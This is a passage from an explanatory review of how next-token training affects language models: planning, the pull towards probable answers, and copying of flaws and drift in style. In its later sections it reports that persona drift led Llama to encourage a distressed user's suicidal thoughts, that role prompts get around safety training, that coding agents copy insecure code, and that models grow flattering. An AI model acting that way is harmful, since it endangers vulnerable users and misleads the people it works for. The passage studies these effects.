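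The task uses a hidden graph in which each parent node has many children. The model trains on triples made of two children and then their shared parent, such as "shoes, spies, sneakers". It never sees the graph itself. It must infer from the triples which children belong to which parent, and then generate triples of its own without a question to answer. A triple earns credit only if both children really belong to the parent, the triple is absent from the training data, and the model has not already produced it. The score is

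(number of different, valid, new triples) ÷ (number of triples generated).

An efficient method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children, which requires the model to learn only which children belong to which parent. Next-token training encourages a less efficient method, because the model already has both children as input when it predicts the parent and can name the parent they share. The parent then doesn't help the model learn how to choose the children, so it must learn directly which second child can follow each first child. With 100 parents and 50 children per parent, it must learn about 250,000 pairs instead of 5,000 parent-child links.

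Nagarajan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on a mixture of the next-token loss and the hidden-answer loss. On sibling discovery and a related task about triangles, it scored nearly five times as high as the model trained on the next-token loss alone. Both models generated one token at a time. Most of the next-token model's failures were copies of training examples rather than invalid triples. Diffusion improved scores by up to five times in models with about 90 million parameters, but the hidden-answer loss helped models of that size little or not at all.

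Putting the parent first should make sibling discovery easier for a next-token model, just as reversal did for the path-star task. Reordering would not help with the triangle task, because the model must produce three nodes that all connect to each other, and no node is a better starting point than the others.

These results show that next-token training can need far more data, which is a weaker finding than the near-total failure on path-star graphs. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In their tests on news summaries, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset. A simpler method also restored some of the missing variety. When each training example began with a random string, using a new random string at generation time produced varied output even with greedy decoding.

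Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a similar mechanism could harm the fiction a model writes. In their example, Alex and his friend Bob are fighting an evil king when Bob suddenly turns on Alex. After Alex defeats him, Bob reveals that he is a double agent who lost on purpose, and passes on secrets that lead to the king's defeat. The author must have planned this explanation before writing the betrayal. But a model in training predicts the resolution with the betrayal and the confession already in its input, so it can do this without a plan. Without the plan, the betrayal looks arbitrary, and the model may learn to write arbitrary twists and force a resolution onto them.

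This is a conjecture, and Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is hard to test. The analogy with the puzzle is also loose. A wrong first node makes the whole path wrong, but a novelist who writes an unplanned betrayal can still invent a good reason for it fifty pages later. In real stories, hints of a twist also tend to be spread over many sentences, so a model can learn the connection from more than one token. Researchers have measured contradictions in generated stories, but a contradiction can have causes other than a missing plan.

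Countdown offers a closer parallel. From the numbers 90, 8, 20 and 50, a player can reach 24 with 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Teoh and colleagues found that most of the models' false equations came last. Their explanation is that the models chose early steps that made the target unreachable, then wrote a false equation that ended in the right number. With next-latent prediction at its shortest range, 54.8% of the final equations were true, compared with 42.3% for the next-best method. Poor planning can therefore produce a forced ending like this, at least in arithmetic.

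### Planning inside ordinary models

Evidence of planning in an ordinary language model would show that next-token training doesn't always prevent it. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look, because a poet often chooses the rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The study examined features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a concept or a word.

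*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) singles out one of their experiments as the clearest evidence. The researchers suppressed the features for the word the model was going to rhyme with and activated those for another word. This changed the ending only if they intervened at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. The experiment tests whether features at the line break cause the later choice of rhyme, since a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would not respond to a change made so early.

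The evidence from open models is less consistent. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looks for two signs: a representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and words in the second line that make the rhyme easier to reach. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used simple classifiers to read the coming rhyme from the hidden states. The classifiers worked much better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than anywhere in the second line, and the signal at the line break emerged only as models got larger.

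But a classifier can find information that the model never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with a line ending in "laid". The model did little planning at the start of the line, and features for the approaching end of a line became active about halfway through. When *Planning or Improvisation?* repeated the line-break intervention on open models, the intervention never affected the rhyme. That study could detect a plan only through features that produce the rhyme word, so it may have missed a plan stored in another form. There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a plan at the line break, but it is still unclear whether the open models do.

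How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and compressed their hidden states into short codes. They measured how much information the computation on the prompt carried about the model's state at each later token. In text from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In a path-finding task, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

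Both next-token and multi-token models showed this pattern. On short paths, next-token models were right 92% of the time and multi-token models 88%. On longer paths, next-token models were right 60% of the time and multi-token models 85%. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy, so random choice would be right 67% of the time, and the next-token models' 60% is not evidence of skill. The hidden states still contained more information about the unwritten correct path than about the decoy. Next-token training can therefore produce some preparation for later tokens, but on the harder task it was not enough to choose well.

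### From small graphs to large models

Even the path-star task becomes solvable with next-token training if the model memorises the graph beforehand. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2026) trained transformers and Mamba on the edges of a single large graph, so that the prompt only had to name the goal. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, the models predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. They did so even when the loss counted only the first step of each training path, although by the earlier argument that step should then have been nearly impossible to learn.

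The models avoided the long chain of look-ups. As they memorised the edges, they placed nodes from the same path close together in their internal representation, so the right first step was whichever neighbour of the start was nearest to the goal. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not fully understand why this arrangement forms. They also reproduced the original failure when graphs were given in the prompt instead of memorised. A large model planning an essay or a story draws much of its material from memory, so the failure on unfamiliar graphs may overstate how hard such planning is for it.

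Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models, that earlier training on step-by-step solutions might make the puzzle easy, and that they do not know whether the failure extends to everyday text. A chain of thought would avoid the failure directly, because a model that first writes the path from W back to M can then copy it in the right order without facing the hard first step. Rewards for correct answers also help because the model trains on its own attempts instead of on a revealed solution.

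The puzzle therefore shows that next-token training can keep a network from learning a plan that the same network could learn with another objective. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in a model trained on much of the internet. The failure is most likely when a model is asked for a verdict or an opening on unfamiliar material and has to write it before doing the work it depends on.

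## The pull towards probable answers

A model that has learned how to do a task still does it less reliably when the correct answer is an unusual piece of text. McCoy and colleagues predicted this in 2023. They argued that because language models are trained to predict internet text, they should do better when the task, the answer or the input is common, even if the task has only one right answer and a simple rule for finding it.

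Models should do better on common tasks because these appear more often in the training text, giving the model more examples to learn from. Common answers have an advantage whenever the model is unsure, because its training favours what people usually write. Common inputs should help only if the task depends on something the model must have learned about that particular input, so McCoy and colleagues expected the effect of common inputs to be the weakest.

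### Deciphering a message as inference

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide the answers to puzzles. Decoding it means moving every letter back 13 places, whether or not the message makes sense.

A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly has several possible messages to choose from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer is proportional to the product of two factors:

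P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the answer fits the enciphered letters. The second, the prior, is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, regardless of the enciphered letters. A perfect decoder gives zero likelihood to every answer but one, so the prior has no effect. An imperfect decoder also gives some likelihood to near misses, so the prior can affect which answer it chooses.

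One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", which McCoy and colleagues made by altering the last word of an ordinary sentence. In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose that, by the model's imperfect reckoning, "bjy" is 20 times as likely to appear if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. Then

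P("owl" | letters) ÷ P("own" | letters) = 20 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,

and the wrong word wins by 50 to 1. The right word would win only if the letters favoured it by more than 1,000 to 1.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did write "own". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". On sentences altered this way, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the more plausible word more often than the correct one.

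The less a model has learned about a cipher, the more its answers should depend on the prior probability of the text. A shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer online than rot-13. When GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in the shift-12 cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, but the rest has little to do with the input. With a shift of 10, some of its answers were famous lines, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Those answers were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct text, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

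McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should resemble that of a system that carries out this calculation, not that the network itself does so. Some errors need a more complicated version of the account. GPT-4 once decoded the word "decision" as "decryption", which is much rarer in ordinary text but fits the prompt's instructions about a cipher. A prior that depends on the whole prompt would explain this error.

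*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measures such a prior almost in isolation. The researchers gave three small open models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters contain no message, so every shift is equally plausible and any preference must come from the model. All three models favoured some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one, which the researchers suggest may reflect Julius Caesar's use of a shift of 3.

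### GPT-4 on common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words. The least probable answers are nonsense, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay". The versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel.

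| Task | What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Answer | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of words | Answer | 97 | 53 |
| Translate from Pig Latin | Answer | 83 | 28 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of Pig Latin | 42 | 23 |
| Join the first or second letters of words | Which letters | 76 | 3 |
| Sort words alphabetically or in reverse | Direction | 80 | 32 |
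| Encode rot-13 | Input | 21 | 11 |

Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain these gaps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Sorting numbers is a useful control because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, while it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order.

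GPT-4's accuracy at counting the items in a list was also more closely related to how often the correct number appears in web text than to the number's size. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly, but it also answered 30 when there were 29. GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which fits the pattern less well because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

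As expected, the input's probability mattered less. Rare inputs had a clear effect on GPT-4's accuracy at encoding text in rot-13, but not at reversing words, translating into Pig Latin or forming acronyms. The effect was large only when the answer was a fact about the input. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

Rare words can also make models worse at judging grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) asked base models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Accuracy on one type of passive sentence, which was among the worst-affected constructions, fell from 91% with common words to 76% with very rare ones. These were base models, so the effect does not require post-training.

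Models do better on common tasks mainly because of the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) provides controlled evidence by planting two tasks in the training text at chosen frequencies and training models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, so how rare a task a model can learn depends on its size.

The preference for probable answers is more closely connected to the objective, since next-token training teaches a model which continuations are probable. But McCoy and colleagues tested finished commercial models and did not compare them with a model trained on the same text with another objective. A masked diffusion model would also learn which sentences are common, and might make the same mistakes. McCoy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so unlucky sampling did not cause the errors. Greedy decoding may have made some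 errors more frequent, though, since it turns a slight preference for the wrong word into a wrong answer every time.

### What reasoning training changed

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, to see whether rewards for good reasoning had removed the effects. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. GPT-4 had scored close to 47% on the most probable answers, so o1-preview was much better overall, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how probable the answer was.

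The gap between common and rare tasks, in contrast, almost disappeared. The model scored 100% at joining the first letters of words and 99.9% at joining the second letters. The researchers suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with "i", so comparing first letters was no longer enough. The model now sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded messages with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12, but only when the messages were improbable.

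OpenAI hid the text of o1-preview's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which provides another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, the model tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even though its accuracy on the common and rare versions was nearly identical. In the other three pairs of tasks, both versions took about the same number of tokens.

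McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. The prior may affect each step of the chain of thought, as it does a direct answer. Or the model may consider several lines of reasoning and favour the one that leads to the most plausible answer. OpenAI had not published the details of o1-preview's training, so the comparison with GPT-4 cannot show which change produced the improvement. McCoy and colleagues mention letting a model run Python code as one remedy, since a program that shifts letters works equally well on any message.

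### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

A model's prior can also favour the familiar answer to a whole puzzle. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, but a model may still give the answer about the horse.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs of this kind by changing a few words in riddles from the internet. They gave each version ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also tested 100 people.

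| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell the least. In about 91% of their errors on these riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still had a trick. People more often made the opposite mistake of taking a real riddle literally.

The best evidence that memory caused the errors comes from a separate test. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness at reasoning should instead lower both scores together.

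However, none of the models used an extended reasoning mode. The prompt also required a definite answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reason through the problem. The scores therefore apply only to quick answers from early-2026 models, and a model that reasons first might detect the change.

Earlier results suggest that reasoning helps but is not always enough. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions. Prompts that encouraged structured thinking improved the scores but did not close the gap.

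The pull towards a known solution does not appear with every published puzzle. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from logic puzzles so that the original solution became one of several valid ones. Three open models chose the original solution at most 1.3 percentage points more often than forecast from other features of their behaviour, which is well within the margin of error. Nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles in training. Even if they had, the solution to one logic puzzle among thousands is much less familiar than the answer to a famous riddle.

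The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, received several entries about strong priors. In one, called "resisting correction", a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo. McCoy and colleagues compare this task with their altered cipher messages because models often corrected the typo. In another, "memo trap", a model has to write a famous saying with a new ending, but may write the usual one instead. Larger models can do worse on such tasks because they have memorised more text. This is compatible with their advantage on rare tasks, since a model can learn an unusual rule and still have a stronger memory of the usual answer.

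### Current models and Humanity's First Exam

The latest models rarely fail simple tasks on a single try, so researchers have begun to measure how consistently they succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in groups of four that differ in small details such as names or layout. A model passes a group only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

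The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 86% of the groups on average. They got at least one answer right in every group. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would pass about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual rate is higher because failures are concentrated on particular questions. A strong prior could cause these repeated failures, but so could consistently missing an object in a picture.

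Most of the errors have little to do with probable text. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception, mainly mistakes about position and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The errors most relevant to priors are the 8% in which a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, which amount to less than 1% of all answers. The figure is approximate, because another AI model classified the errors, and accepting a false premise is not always the same mistake as recalling a famous puzzle.

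Even this low rate is hard to apply to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes got wrong, which probably makes failures more common than in an ordinary sample. People can also accept a false premise. When the researchers asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

The exam also contains instructions that require a model to suppress what it would normally write. Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased the share of groups they passed by an average of 28.5 percentage points on these instructions, but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. More reasoning evidently helps a model override its usual response. But it also helped with sorting and arithmetic, so the improvement may come from more careful work in general.

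### When a prior helps and when it misleads

Relying on what people usually write is sensible when the input may contain mistakes. If a message ends with "a bridge of their owl", the writer probably meant "own". People make similar corrections. Participants in one experiment read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues, who cite the experiment, expect that people who decoded the "owl" sentence would make GPT-4's mistake too.

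The prior can help even with a cipher that contains no errors, because the model's own decoding is unreliable. In the earlier calculation, a model that reads "bjy" as "own" is right 50 times out of 51 if its messages come from ordinary English. Suppose instead that they come from a test in which "owl" and "own" are equally common. The prior odds are then 1 to 1 and the letters favour "owl" by 20 to 1, so a model that still uses the prior from ordinary English and writes "own" is wrong 20 times out of 21.

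Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the models in their riddle study. Almost every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so it may be rational to expect one. They reply that, whatever one calls this strategy, the models still did not check whether the question needed a trick. This reply is convincing for the altered riddles. The defence explains why a model might start the question expecting a trick, but the question includes the word "Monday", so there is no ambiguity for the prior to resolve.

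In other cases, the right choice depends on the request. A model should fix the typos in a letter if an editor asks for a corrected copy, but keep them if a lawyer asks for an exact transcript. A model that always corrects typos will give the lawyer an inaccurate transcript.

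## Matching the apparent writer: copied flaws and drifting voice

The preference for probable answers reflects what people in general tend to write, but a model predicts better if it also takes into account who seems to be writing. A contract will probably stay formal, and a program with one mistake in it will probably contain others. The prediction loss therefore rewards a model for inferring the kind of writer and document from the text so far. During generation, the same inference can make the model copy the flaws in a prompt or drift into a different voice.

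### How a few sloppy lines change the prediction

Let z stand for a kind of writer. By the rules of probability,

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | z, text) × P(z | text), summed over all writers z.

The first factor is the probability that a given writer would continue the text in a certain way. The second is the probability that this writer produced the text so far. The prediction is therefore a weighted average over possible writers. The model that was 99% noise was also a weighted average, with a good model and a random generator as its two writers.

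Suppose there are only two programmers. The careful one writes a sloppy line 2% of the time, the careless one 20% of the time, and the careful one wrote 95% of all programs. Because the careless programmer is ten times as likely to write a sloppy line, each sloppy line multiplies the odds that the careless programmer wrote the program by ten. The table shows the result when every line so far is sloppy.

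| Sloppy lines so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Probability that the next line is sloppy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 19.7% |

After three sloppy lines, another one is almost seven times as likely as at the start. This is the right prediction. A model that kept predicting the initial 2.9% would have an average loss about 0.22 nats higher on the next line, counting only whether the line is sloppy. Because even the careless programmer mostly writes clean lines, it takes about eleven clean lines in a row to cancel the effect of one sloppy line.

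Next-token training rewards a model for predicting more flaws after a flawed prompt, but only because flaws in real programs tend to occur together. A user who asks for a program usually wants the version a careful programmer would write, whatever the prompt looks like.

### Buggy examples and false labels

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect in Codex, a family of OpenAI's GPT models further trained on public code. They expected Codex to continue confused code with more confused code, even when it could do better. They wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems, with mistakes such as a count that is off by one. Each prompt contained three solved problems, either all correct or all subtly wrong, followed by a new problem.

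Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions than after the correct ones. The new problems were the same in both cases, so the models were evidently capable of writing better code after the wrong solutions than they did. Telling them to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts had simply been too unfamiliar, because public code contains many bugs of this kind.

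*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the buggy examples reduced their accuracy more. A larger model may be better at detecting subtle bugs, which would give it more evidence that the writer is careless.

Buggy code in a prompt can also lead to a buggy program without the model imitating the bug. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on finishing programs whose first part contained a potential bug. On one benchmark, their success rates fell from 41–55% without the bug to 0.5–3% with it. The models' most common completions were the same in both cases, which suggests that they didn't adjust for the bug, so the finished program was faulty even though the ending was normal. In the Codex test, the bugs were in other, finished programs, so they could affect the new one only by changing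 the model's predictions.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside the network to find where bad examples take effect. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples of classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In the misleading prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For instance, all plants might be labelled as sports, all sports as animals and all animals as plants. With 40 such examples, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correct ones. It also became twice as likely to choose the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was copying the pattern rather than guessing at random.

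The copying happened late in the computation. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert its state after any layer into token probabilities. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and false labels until about layer 14, then rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. Removing the layers after layer 16 raised accuracy with false labels from 37% to 48%, and lowered it with correct labels only from 66% to 64%. In two other models, the improvement was less than three points. Some attention heads, the components that look up earlier tokens, copied labels from previous examples. Removing five of these heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and false labels.

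False labels are an ambiguous test, because consistent relabelling could be an instruction to use the words in a new way. People routinely teach models new tasks through examples, and a model that ignored those examples would be less useful. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 base models learned better from examples but were less able to resist misleading ones.

The number of flawed examples also matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), four or five worked examples with wrong reasoning made little difference, but 40 halved accuracy on school mathematics problems and questions about dates. This is consistent with the two-writer calculation, where three lines were enough because each was strong evidence of carelessness. When each example is weaker evidence, it takes more of them to have the same effect.

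### Insecure code and current coding agents

Models from 2026 still copy flaws from their surroundings. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. The agents had to fill in missing code in real C or C++ software, at a place where a mistake could let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure or insecure.

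All five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote secure code less often in the insecure projects. The average difference was 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, succeeding 91% of the time in secure projects and 42% in insecure ones. There was no neutral version because the missing piece could not be separated from its project. The difference therefore combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code.

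In a second experiment, three agents wrote 96 small web applications, either alone or in a folder that already contained up to five others. The existing applications were unrelated to the new one, and the agents did not need to read them. On average, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing ones were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. The effect is therefore much weaker when the surrounding code is irrelevant to the task.

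Telling an agent to follow the existing code style strengthened both effects. For the model GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure neighbours rose from 4.5 to 9 points. A warning not to carry over bugs from existing code removed the harm for Claude Opus 5 but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also made secure neighbours less helpful than they were under the style instruction, so it seems to have reduced copying in general.

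When asked to review their own insecure code, the agents found the vulnerability they had copied in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what caused a choice, but these agree with the controlled comparison. The result is hard to attribute to next-token prediction alone, because programmers usually want new code to match the old and post-training may have rewarded agents for matching it.

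Chatbots imitate some features of a user's writing and not others. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The models largely did not reproduce misspellings or grammatical mistakes, but their replies to poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary had the same weaknesses. A one-point improvement in one aspect of the English, on a four-point scale, went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply, on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of 0.21 points.

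An AI judge gave these scores, and its quality ratings agreed only moderately with those of two people. A badly organised request may also be harder to understand, which would make the reply worse even without imitation. The contrast with spelling is still informative. A chatbot continues a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the assistant's spelling is almost always perfect in post-training text. The assistant's organisation and vocabulary vary more, so the user's writing has more room to affect them.

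### Chatbots that adopt each other's instructions

During a long conversation, the model keeps getting more evidence about the writer, and its voice can change as a result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message to the chatbot under test with a standard question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A small program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the program's confidence that the answer was in French.

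In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, the chatbots followed their own instructions less and less over eight rounds. They also began to follow their partner's instructions, though they had never seen those instructions, only the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the architecture was responsible. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed level while the chatbot wrote a reply but dropped sharply after each new message from its partner. A method that increased this attention improved adherence to the prompt and balanced adherence against performance better than two alternatives did. Fading attention can explain why a chatbot stops writing French, but it does not by itself explain why the chatbot becomes joyful. If the model infers the style of a conversation from all its messages, we would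 expect it to pick up its partner's manner. The two explanations are compatible, since a system prompt that receives little attention is also weak evidence of which style to use.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot without special instructions can also drift away from its usual manner. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure this from a model's internal activity in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the network's activations over the answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, for each role.

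The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average vector for the model's ordinary answers and the average for all the roles it fully played. A reply's position on the axis shows how closely the model's state resembles its usual one. In all three models, the roles varied mainly along a direction similar to this axis. Roles such as reviewer and consultant were near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard were near the other.

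The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that revealed emotional distress, pressed the model to describe its own experience or asked for a particular literary voice tended to cause the largest shifts. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the model near its usual position.

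A reply's position depended mainly on the message just before it. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from users' messages becoming more emotional or insistent as a conversation goes on. In one conversation, Qwen moved away from the assistant's end after a request to play a criminal information broker. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought it back, and it then refused half the time to explain how to obtain a fake passport.

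The further a model's first reply was from the assistant's end, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The kind of persona also mattered, since angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually moved away from its usual position and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

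To prevent such shifts, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If h is the network's activation at some layer, v the axis scaled to length one, and τ the minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applied to several neighbouring layers of Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training. Performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer overall. In the replayed conversation, Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

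This intervention is good evidence that the measured direction affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it. But the three models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none used extended reasoning. The users were also simulated, so the study does not show how often real conversations cause such shifts.

### Where conversations between models end up

When two models talk to each other, each one's style becomes part of the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They used a separate program to turn each reply into a vector representing its content and style, then subtracted the average vector for that topic.

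When models debated copies of themselves, the debates began similarly and then moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model. The regions were broad but distinct, and they also appeared when the models had no side to defend. Ko and Geiping call them attractor-like, after the states to which a physical system tends to return. For example, they judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and that Grok 4.1 was the most inclined to disagree.

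To measure how one model affects another, they compared model A's last reply in a debate with model B, written m, with the last replies that A and B gave when debating themselves, written s_A and s_B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) ÷ |s_B − s_A|².

The score is 0 if A ends in its usual place and 1 if it moves the whole way in B's direction. The average was lowest for Claude Haiku, at 0.27, and highest for GPT-4.1 nano, at 0.67. These figures probably overstate the influence, because if A's reply in the debate with itself happened to fall unusually far from B's, an ordinary reply would look like a move towards B. Final replies also moved a long way in directions unrelated to the partner, so the models did not simply move towards each other.

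Changes in specific traits are more direct evidence that style can spread from one model to another without any instruction to imitate it. Models that debated Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation than they did when debating themselves. Models that debated GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or a small version of Gemini became more flattering.

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Ko and Geiping say this happened in more than 90% of such conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used. If each reply were 10% more enthusiastic than the last, enthusiasm would be almost seven times as strong after 20 replies (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). Amplification is not a general rule, however, since in Ko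 and Geiping's neutral discussions each model's opinion settled at a stable level instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

### The assistant as a character

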